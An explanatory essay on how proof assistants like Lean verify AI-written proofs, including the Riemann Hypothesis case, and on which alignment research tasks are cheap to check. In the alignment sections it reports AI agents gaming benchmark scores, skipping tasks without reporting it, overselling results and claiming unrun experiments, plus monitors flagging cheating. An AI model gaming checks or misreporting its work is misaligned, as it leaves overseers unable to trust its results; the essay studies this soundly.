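A proof assistant can check every step of a mathematical proof written in its language, so checkers don't always have to rely on samples or second opinions. The best-known test came in November 2026, when a mathematician at Anthropic released an AI-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, about 17 million lines long. Nobody could have read it all, but a day later the communities that maintain the proof assistant Lean announced that it was correct. Checking a proof can therefore be far quicker than producing it, even for one of the hardest problems in mathematics. But the computers did only part of the checking that mathematicians usually do.

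### How a proof assistant works

A Lean file states theorems and proves them. This example says that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

Everything before the symbol `:=` is the formal statement that if two natural numbers m and n are even, then m + n is even. The rest is the proof. Because m and n are even, m = a + a and n = b + b for some numbers a and b, so m + n = 2(a + b). The word `omega` calls a routine that fills in the arithmetic.

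Lean expands this text into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each of them. If someone changed `Even (m + n)` to `Odd (m + n)`, the kernel would reject every attempted proof. It applies the same rules whether a person, a routine such as `omega` or an AI system wrote the proof, so mathematicians have to trust the kernel but not whatever produced the proof. Subramanian's notes on an MIT lecture, *Lean* (2026), describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

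The kernel is software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that people found very few serious ones for many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026 and discoveries briefly spiked. Some people then worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless told to.

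The usual protection against a kernel bug is to export the proof to a plain file and run several kernels on it. Different people have written these kernels in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares kernels on the same tests, had 36 kernels by December 2026.

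Independent kernels could still share a mistake if the logic they all implement were flawed. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper about a kernel written in Lean, points out that such a kernel can be formally verified, because Lean is a language for proofs as well as programs. Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

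### What a successful check leaves to people

The kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement says what the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. One might write it like this:

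```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This statement is false, although it looks right. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, but no proof of it will pass.

Errors that make a statement too easy are more dangerous. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. Suppose someone writes that, for every N, there are two different primes above N whose difference is at most 2:

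```
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, p > N ∧ q > N ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ q ∧ q - p ≤ 2
```

In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 5 − 11 is 0. Any two primes above N therefore satisfy the condition as long as p is the larger. An AI system could prove this in a few lines from the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes, and every kernel would accept the proof.

A file can also add axioms, which Lean takes as true without proof. An agent that is stuck on a step could declare it an axiom. A Lean command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including the placeholder that marks an unfinished proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so any other axiom in the list is easy to notice.

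Human time goes into reading the statement, and the amount varies enormously. If Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contains the definitions, an expert may need to read only a line or two. Otherwise she has to check the definitions as well. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines that are not in Mathlib, according to Xena.

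The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of an important kind of algebraic structure. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, which would take about 93 hours to read at a minute per line. Xena's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups, and says the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is reasonable evidence, because a wrong definition would often make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But it wouldn't reveal an error like the twin-prime one, which makes a theorem easier to prove.

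### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is a function of complex numbers, and its zeros (the inputs where it equals 0) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that claimed proofs of this conjecture appear every year and almost all are wrong.

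Levent Alpöge worked on the problem with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November 2026, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). On 20 November he released 175,187 files of Lean code and no mathematical paper. The code also proves the generalised hypothesis for a related family, the Dirichlet L-functions. Mathlib's formal statement of the original hypothesis, which the code had to prove, fits on one long line. Rearranged slightly, without changing its meaning, it reads:

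```
∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 → z ≠ 1 → (¬∃ k : ℕ, z = -2 * (k + 1)) → z.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if zeta is zero at z, and z is not 1 or one of the known zeros −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of z is 1/2. The statement has to exclude 1 because zeta has no finite value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

An expert who trusts Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta` can compare this line with the textbook version in minutes. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they developed the theory behind that definition and used it to prove a classical theorem about primes. Their definitions had therefore already been used in a correct proof, and neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted them to make the new proof easier.

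On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed the statement. It reports that the checkers confirmed four things:

- The formal statement is Mathlib's own, which experts in Lean and number theory had already examined.
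- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found on their own machines.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several kernels accept the proof, including two that come with proofs of their own reliability.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that con-leche accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and that a kernel called nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The five formal statements and the parts of Mathlib they rest on total 51,692 declarations (Lean's units of definition and proof), while the full proof has about 1.47 million.

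Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as did Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Although a version of Claude helped both to write the proof and to check it, the verdict comes from the kernels, and both mathematicians published enough for others to repeat the runs. The result could still be wrong if Mathlib's definition of zeta had an unnoticed fault, or if every kernel failed in the same way, but neither seems likely.

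Automatic checking can also make an AI system useful even when almost all of its attempts fail. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes per review, a person whose AI system succeeded once in a thousand attempts would spend about 1,800 hours on reviews before she had a good draft. With a proof assistant, the kernel rejects the failures and she reads the formal statement once.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reports that it proves the same five theorems and that six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that nobody had documented a serious error in the original proof by the end of November.

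The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported. The listing doesn't imply doubt about the proof, because the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A Lean file on a personal website meets none of these conditions by itself.

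### Proofs that people have to read

Mathematicians usually take months to check the proof of a major result (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Sometimes they can't finish. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. Referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on it but could not certify it as a whole, according to The Indian Express. Hales then set out to have a computer check it. Translating the proof into formal language took about 20 work-years and produced around 500,000 lines.

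Human refereeing can also work well. In 1993, after Andrew Wiles had presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as complete in a series of lectures, a reviewer found a serious gap in it. Wiles needed another year to repair the gap. Confirming the flaw was much easier than fixing it, but noticing it took a reader who knew the subject well.

AI-written prose makes proofs harder to check because it is convincing whether or not the argument holds. Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields Medalist, says in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that bad mathematicians used to be bad writers too, so a referee could often tell from the writing that something was wrong.

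The Riemann Hypothesis allows a rough comparison between checking by people and checking by machines. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with other mathematicians months earlier. They were still working through it after the Lean community had finished checking Alpöge's 17 million lines. The comparison is partly unfair to prose proofs, because Masullo hadn't finished writing his. The difference in checking time also doesn't show that his proof is less likely to be right.

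### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, with both a formal and an ordinary proof. The result covers a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean can check a proof with or without such a force, but a person has to read the statement to know which version it covers.

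Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) says that OpenAI put its results fully into Lean. A later preprint, which The Indian Express describes without naming, argued that the formal proof doesn't correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. If so, the theorem may still be true, because the Lean code can prove it by a different route. But the Lean check would then say nothing about the paper's own argument, and a mathematician who wanted to borrow a step from the paper would have to check that step herself. (On the day he released the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result.)

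On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, and the next day it withdrew three. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. None of the three had a Lean proof. The case shows how an error that checking misses can spread to work that depends on it.

According to OpenAI's repository, 300 of the remaining 719 have a formal proof of their main result in Lean. Xena counts 290 results that come with Lean code, but in about 38 of those cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, which would leave about 250. For example, one manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary that appears in the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper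 "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it does.

By either count, more than 400 main results have no formal proof. Experts have found impressive work among the manuscripts, but also errors and unreadable texts, according to Vedomosti's summary of *Financial Times* reporting. If a specialist took a week to referee each manuscript, which would be quick for research mathematics, 419 would take about eight years of full-time work. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, objects in *The Indian Express* that the release leaves this work to researchers who will do it unpaid.

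In mid-November, Xena's author wrote that even for many of the manuscripts with Lean code, nobody had yet systematically compared the statements or run the other checks, though he had no reason to expect failures. Dozens of people had rushed to check the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous theorem whose formal statement already existed, but hundreds of less famous theorems, each with its own statement to read, attracted much less attention, although any one of them would often be easier to check.

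### Is a proof that nobody understands worth having?

Alpöge himself doesn't fully understand his proof. He said Claude had far outpaced him near the end and that he wasn't an expert in some of the mathematics it used. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he also conceded the code was "full of garbage", and that a widely quoted figure of 250,000 pages for a readable version was a joke. Other mathematicians immediately began turning the code into something people can learn from.

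| Date in 2026 | Attempt to explain or simplify the proof | Length | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 November | Rubinstein's working guide, second version | 265 pages | An outline that still relies on 13 unproved hypotheses |
| 25 November | Lean rewrite by Sernau and colleagues | 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in a more readable edition | A complete formal proof |
| By about 30 November | Two detailed expositions | 1,687 and 1,155 pages | Largely AI-assisted accounts that no independent person had fully reviewed |
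| 2 December | A note by Olga Holtz of Berkeley | 6 pages | The central idea |

Root.cz describes one of the main ideas as a conflict between divisibility and size. The proof constructs objects that must be divisible by very large numbers but can't themselves be large. A simple case shows why this conflict is useful. A non-negative whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 must be zero. Getting from there to the zeta function takes much more work, and the thirteen hypotheses in Rubinstein's guide indicate how much remained to be explained two days after the announcement.

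These explanations are ordinary prose, much of it written with AI, so they need the human checking that Lean was supposed to make unnecessary. A mistake in one of them wouldn't affect the theorem, but it could mislead a mathematician who tried to use the method elsewhere.

Several leading mathematicians think it is harmful to solve problems faster than people can absorb the solutions. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao called "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone" damaging to the long-term health of mathematics. He compares open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore the surrounding territory but are not the destination. Failed attempts and partial progress may teach more than the solution does, and when an AI system goes straight to the solution, people no longer have a reason to make those attempts.

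In September, Fields medallists had already warned that AI companies' pursuit of mathematical problems could stop mathematicians from passing on their knowledge. They argued that ideas from AI systems will never be fully alive unless trained people develop them and fit them into the rest of mathematics.

Others have found the results useful. Marcus du Sautoy, a British mathematician, says AI helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without it he would probably have died not knowing the answer. Dongryul Kim, a postdoctoral researcher in London, found in October that one of OpenAI's proofs was directly relevant to his research. The proof simplified his work but did not make clear why the result is true, and he doubts that anyone understands it. He thinks it is good, from a purely mathematical point of view, that the problem is solved, but finds the situation very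 strange. His supervisor, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, says mathematicians need to know why a result is true as well as whether it is.

Much of this disagreement is about whether a theorem is meant to be used or understood. Many results in number theory are conditional on the generalised Riemann Hypothesis. A mathematician with such a result can now drop the condition without reading Alpöge's code, as long as she needs the hypothesis only for Dirichlet L-functions. For her, an unexplained proof is nearly as good as an explained one. Someone who hopes to adapt the method to another problem gains little until somebody explains it. For a mathematician who wants to understand the proof, the assisted time should include the weeks or months of explanation, which makes the speedup much smaller than an estimate based on the one-day check.

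A proof that nobody fully understands is not entirely new. Kevin Buzzard, also of Imperial College London, told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part. But somebody understands each part of those papers, and other mathematicians can ask that person about it.

### The costs that remain

For most research, formalising a proof used to be so slow that it cancelled the benefit of checking it automatically. Even with all the necessary definitions available, a one-page textbook proof took days or weeks, as the mathematician Floris van Doorn explains in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*. At the Kepler project's rate of about 25,000 lines per work-year, writing 17 million lines would take 680 work-years. Much of that length was unnecessary, and the 76,000-line version would take only about three work-years. These figures are rough because lines from different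 projects aren't equivalent, but they show why almost nobody formalised new research by hand.

AI has changed this more than anything else in the cases above. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had formalised a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. Hales wrote in October that automatic formalisation had become "a practical reality". Formalisation still needs substantial computing power. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine the Fermat code, his machine ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even a company with a very capable model doesn't yet formalise everything it produces. OpenAI published more than half of its manuscripts without a formal proof of the main result.

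Checking what a proof assumes can also take longer than running the kernel. On 29 November, Axiom announced an extension of Alpöge's method to a wider class of zeta functions. An independent check the next day found that the code compiled and depended on exactly three additional axioms, which the company had disclosed. Each stands for a published theorem. The kernel can't check whether the axioms match those theorems, so a person has to, and Root.cz considered the result unconfirmed until someone did. If one of the axioms claimed slightly more than the published theorem, the extension might prove nothing.

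In pure mathematics, machine checking nearly removes the limit on how fast researchers can establish that a formal statement is true. They are then limited by the time it takes to read the statement and its assumptions, which may be minutes when a trusted library supplies the definitions and weeks when it doesn't. People have to build that library first, and they can reuse it only where many results share the same concepts.

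Most research questions never reach this point. A researcher who wants to know whether a language model gives more false answers to long questions could use Lean to confirm that she derived her formula for the error rate correctly. But she would still have to decide whether a refusal counts as an answer, and a proof checker cannot check that decision.

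## Which alignment research tasks are cheap to check

Alignment research ranges from training code, which a computer can test in minutes, to arguments about AI systems that don't exist yet. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a precise score improved. In "normal science", they rely on experiments, predictions and mathematics. In conceptual research, they have no experiment or proof to settle the question, so they can only think and argue. Carlsmith thinks humans have a weak record of evaluating conceptual research, because disagreements in fields such as philosophy and futurism are so persistent. He is more optimistic about automating alignment experiments, which he compares to experiments in biology or physics that run at the speed of a computer.

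One project can include all three kinds of work, so it helps to look at individual tasks.

### Four tests of verification cost

Four questions give a rough idea of how much work a task will take to check:

- *Does a trusted measurement exist?* If so, a program may be able to do much of the checking.
- *Does it track what the researcher cares about?* If it is only a proxy metric, somebody also has to judge what a better score means.
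- *How soon would an error show?* An error that appears within minutes may only require a rerun, but months of other work can come to depend on one that stays hidden.
- *What would an escaped error cost?* The more harm it could do, the more thorough the check has to be.

High stakes alone don't make checking slow. In Lijo's example, where a model errs in 10% of drafts, making a missed error a hundred times as harmful only raises the best checking time from about 12 minutes to 35. But checking for longer may not help if no measurement exists or if the measurement tracks the wrong thing.

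The table applies the four tests to one example of each kind of task. The entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Task | Trusted measurement | Tracks the goal | When an error would show | Cost of an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering: speeding up the code that scores an honesty test | Yes, the old code's output | Closely | Minutes to days | Usually a rerun |
| Fixed benchmark: making a small model less likely to agree with users' mistakes | Yes, the benchmark | Partly | Hours, with a hidden test | Researchers adopt a method that doesn't work |
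| Building an evaluation: writing a test of whether agents exploit loopholes | Only for planted cases | Uncertain | Often months | Every study that uses the test inherits the flaw |
| Interpretability: claiming that part of a model represents whether a statement is true | Partly, through interventions | Partly | Days to months | High if a safety monitor relies on the claim |
| Theorem with agreed definitions: proving how many tests rule out a given failure rate | Yes, a proof assistant | Closely | Minutes | Usually low |
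| Conceptual research: arguing that honesty has the advantage in debates between AI systems | No | No measurement to judge | Years, or never | Years of misdirected research |
| Judging that a new system is safe to deploy | Only proxies | Uncertain | Perhaps only after deployment | Possibly catastrophic |

### Engineering and infrastructure

When researchers replace working code, they can check the new version against the old one. For example, to check faster scoring code for an honesty test, a researcher can run both versions on a few hundred stored answers and compare the scores. This takes minutes and reveals any difference on those answers, but not mistakes that both versions share.

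An existing program can serve the same purpose when agents rewrite much larger ones. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* mentions that Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, was converted to another programming language in a week. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects this kind of work to advance very quickly. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he predicts that by the end of 2026 agents will succeed about half the time at some software tasks that would take people years or even decades. His prediction covers only tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. A reader commenting on the essay suggests that agents do well on such tasks partly because the work is easy to divide among many workers who each know little about the whole. If so, gains may be smaller on tasks that are easy to check but hard to divide.

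Running the code won't show whether the agent did everything the researcher asked for. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt says he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published finding about language models and run some further tests. It often skipped substantial parts of the project without mentioning this in its report. But when he asks a model directly whether it has completed the full instructions, it typically answers that it hasn't. Asking takes seconds, though this is one person's experience with models that are now several versions old.

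### Improving a score on a fixed benchmark

A program can score any number of attempts on a fixed benchmark, so the researcher's main task is to check whether a higher score reflects a real improvement. The easiest adequate way to do this is usually a second test that the agent has never seen and can't query. Two studies at Anthropic show why this second test is necessary and how much researchers can learn from it.

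In the earlier study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one that makes mistakes. The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls "scalable oversight". The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

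(student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (best accuracy − weak model's accuracy).

The student is the strong model after training on the weak model's labels, and the best accuracy is what the strong model achieves after training on correct labels. If the weak model's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the best is 80%, the method scores 0.75 because the student gains 15 of the possible 20 percentage points.

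Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and scored 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 in five days. The agents used 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, so their resources were very different from the researchers'.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they found the correct labels for the five answers they were least sure of by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose. They also trained with many random seeds and kept the result that scored highest by chance. On a set of mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, and on programming problems they ran the proposed solutions to see which worked. Both tricks made the weak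 model's labels unnecessary. Nobody on the team had predicted any of this. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed no more than about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on the chat data, where such tricks were hardest to find, and tried two ideas from it on the mathematics and programming data. One worked on both, but the other failed on programming because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there. When the team tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they implemented it poorly, and they had tried only one simple way of getting judgements from the model.

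Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with those ideas would have. This supports the claim that checking research can be much easier than producing it, at least for ideas that have a score. They expect the difference in effort to shrink if agents search only for high scores, because some of the resulting ideas may be hard to understand.

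### Ten alignment failures and a hidden test

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used a score that was harder to game. It covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a better way to train a small open model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program then tested the trained model on questions the agents never saw.

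Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the program calculated the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that training closed. It combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, its ordinary average is 0.57 but its geometric mean is only 0.4. A method scores zero if there is any benchmark it doesn't improve. The program also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

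Chen and colleagues kept one further benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the method that scored highest during the search beat the original model. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark for each failure to choose one of the leading methods for further testing, so they needed another independent test of the chosen method. They used Petri, an auditing tool that tries to provoke bad behaviour in simulated conversations. The chosen methods did better than the original models on almost every failure and conversation length, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The agents reduced all ten failures but did not eliminate them.

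Having several benchmarks mattered. When the agents optimised for only one, the improvement did not generalise.

A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. Most were unchanged methods that an agent had resubmitted, hoping for a better score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. But the monitor that confirmed each case ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have missed cheating that a different checker would notice.

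*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported that an agent could reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak, so the August result was not the first of its kind.

### A limited comparison with people

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%.

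But the people submitted their ideas without seeing how well they worked, whereas the agents tested and revised about 150 methods per failure. Choosing the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how well the winning method works. The comparison shows how useful it is to test many ideas easily, but not that the agents would have beaten researchers who had the same chance to experiment. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

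The agents would still be the cheaper choice in many projects. Each used about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, so on these tasks people contributed most by choosing and validating the benchmarks.

### Why those tasks were checkable

The ten failures rate well on all four tests. Public benchmarks already existed, several benchmarks together tracked each failure better than one could, each attempt produced a score soon after 30 minutes of training, and a mistake affected only a small experimental model. Chen and colleagues chose them partly for this reason. The study's first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", describes the result more accurately.

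There is no benchmark for a failure that nobody has noticed. Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so testing each attempt would take much longer. The study also didn't test whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks.

In a second experiment, which was closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, using only about 2,400 training examples. Unlike in the main experiments, the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so Petri was not an independent test. The score is promising, but a separate evaluation would be needed to show that the model had become safer in other situations.

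### Building evaluations

If agents can improve almost any score, the hard part is choosing which scores to improve. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

Suppose an agent writes a test of whether coding agents exploit loopholes instead of doing what the user wants. The easiest adequate check starts with running the test on two models whose behaviour is already known, one that researchers have trained to exploit loopholes and one that doesn't exploit them. If the results don't distinguish the models, the test is useless. If they do, a person still has to read a sample of transcripts to see whether the difference comes from the intended behaviour or from something irrelevant, such as one model writing longer answers.

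Agents may also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model under test could behave better after seeing the file name. A human researcher is unlikely to choose such a name, so a reviewer used to human work might not check for this.

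A bad evaluation does more damage than a bad training method because later projects optimise for it. Spending a week checking an evaluation may therefore be worthwhile, even if an AI agent wrote it in an hour.

### Interpretability claims

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. An agent might find that a pattern of activity is stronger when the model reads true statements, and report that the pattern represents whether a statement is true. That evidence is weak because the true statements in the sample may be more familiar to the model, in which case the pattern could represent familiarity.

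The adequate check that takes the least work is for the researcher to strengthen or suppress the pattern and see whether the model's answers change as the claim predicts, then do the same with a random pattern of similar strength for comparison. Carlsmith cites researchers who did something similar with a model whose written reasoning was misleading. They traced how the model had worked backwards to a false answer, then intervened on its internal steps to test their explanation.

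Interventions are usually quick to run, but someone should check the code to confirm that they took place, since agents sometimes report experiments they never ran. The difficulty of checking a result depends more on the breadth of the claim. A few interventions can support the claim that a pattern affects answers to simple factual questions. But showing that a model contains no hidden goal would require ruling out every place and form in which one might exist, which even a long series of failed searches can't do.

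### Theorems and disputed definitions

Suppose an agent proves that 299 independent tests without a failure rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Mathematicians agree on what probability and independence mean, so the easiest adequate check is to run the proof through a proof assistant and read the formal statement. The proof doesn't establish whether a particular set of tests is independent.

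Many concepts in alignment research have no agreed definition. For this reason, Carlsmith classifies attempts to define agency formally as conceptual research, even though the results look like mathematics.

Honesty is another example. Someone might define a system as honest if it never states anything it considers less than 50% likely. An agent could then prove that a certain training method always produces systems that meet this definition, and a proof assistant could confirm every step. But such a system can still mislead people by mentioning only the facts that favour one side, so anyone who counts that as dishonest learns little from the theorem.

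A stricter definition might require that a system's statements never make a listener's beliefs less accurate. Under this definition, selective truths can count as dishonest, but so can a careful true statement that the listener misunderstands. Researchers can't use a proof assistant to choose between the definitions, because both are clear and the disagreement is about which one matches what people want from an honest system.

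An expert could check in minutes whether a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis matched the intended one, because the definitions were already settled. When a definition is disputed, that check becomes the main part of the work, and faster proofs don't shorten it.

A commenter on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues says that in the 1980s and 1990s, aircraft flew into terrain while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required, despite reliability measures that included formal verification. Researchers who studied how pilots and machines work together then introduced ideas such as "mode confusion", in which a pilot misunderstands what the autopilot is set to do. Checking the software more carefully against the specification would not have revealed that problem.

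Formal proofs can still help with a disputed concept. If a definition has an absurd consequence, a proof of that consequence is a good reason to reject the definition. If a theorem holds under every serious definition, people can use it without settling the dispute.

### Conceptual research

In AI debate, a proposal for supervising advanced systems, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Suppose an agent writes an argument that the honest side will have the advantage even when the judge knows far less than the debaters. An adequate check would require at least that several experts, including some who doubt the conclusion, independently try to refute the argument, and that any testable parts be tested by experiment. This could take weeks, and the experts might still disagree.

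Some tasks lack a precise standard but are still easy to check. Nobody can easily write down a rule for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but people judge photographs reliably. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish these tasks from the ones they worry about, "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard and on which human judgement is also systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Experiment and a better theory eventually corrected them, but in alignment research the correction may come too late to prevent harm.

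Greenblatt expects current problems with AI work to last longest on tasks that are hard to check. He thinks overselling, unreported omissions and similar faults have about a 70% chance of greatly decreasing within a year on the kinds of tasks he now gives to agents. But he considers it very likely that they will persist on tasks where experts often disagree, programs can't verify the result, and checking may be little easier than doing the work. AI reviewers may not solve the problem. In his experience, their ratings can correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because runs that cheat or overstate their results accomplish less but look better.

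His evidence comes from his own use of Claude models on unusually difficult tasks, often with little supervision, so we can't use it to estimate how common these faults are. It is still useful for understanding what can go wrong when an agent has more freedom and its work is harder to check.

### Judging the output or the process

When people can't fully judge a piece of research, they may be able to judge how its author produced it. Carlsmith calls the first kind of judgment output-focused evaluation and the second process-focused evaluation. A manager who reviews an employee's code may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee hid on purpose. If she has good reason to trust the employee's intentions, her review can be enough. Researchers often have evidence that they can trust their human colleagues' intentions, but they usually have less evidence of this kind about an AI system.

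They can gather some by testing the system on problems with known answers. Suppose they can check physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third. They could train the system on the easiest problems and see whether it stays accurate on the middle level. If it does, they have some reason to trust it on the hardest. They might also examine its internal activity for signs that it is trying to deceive them. (A system that deliberately sabotaged research could distort much of this evidence, and guarding against that requires stricter checks.)

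The step to the third level remains a guess because nobody can measure accuracy there. For the same reason, Bowkis and colleagues doubt that training on easily checked tasks is enough. For example, a system that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests may be no better at designing a test that measures honesty properly. Process-focused evidence is therefore most convincing when the new task closely resembles tasks that researchers can already check.

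### Turning conceptual claims into experiments

Optimists reply that researchers can usually find a way to test a conceptual claim by experiment. Carlsmith points out that they can now test some ideas about deception and the supervision of advanced AI that were purely theoretical when first proposed. Leike gives an example in *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 post. It was once unclear whether large amounts of reinforcement learning would make models deceptive. Some early models trained this way did show worrying behaviour, such as cheating on tests of their code, and researchers could then study it directly. He now thinks alignment "increasingly looks solvable".

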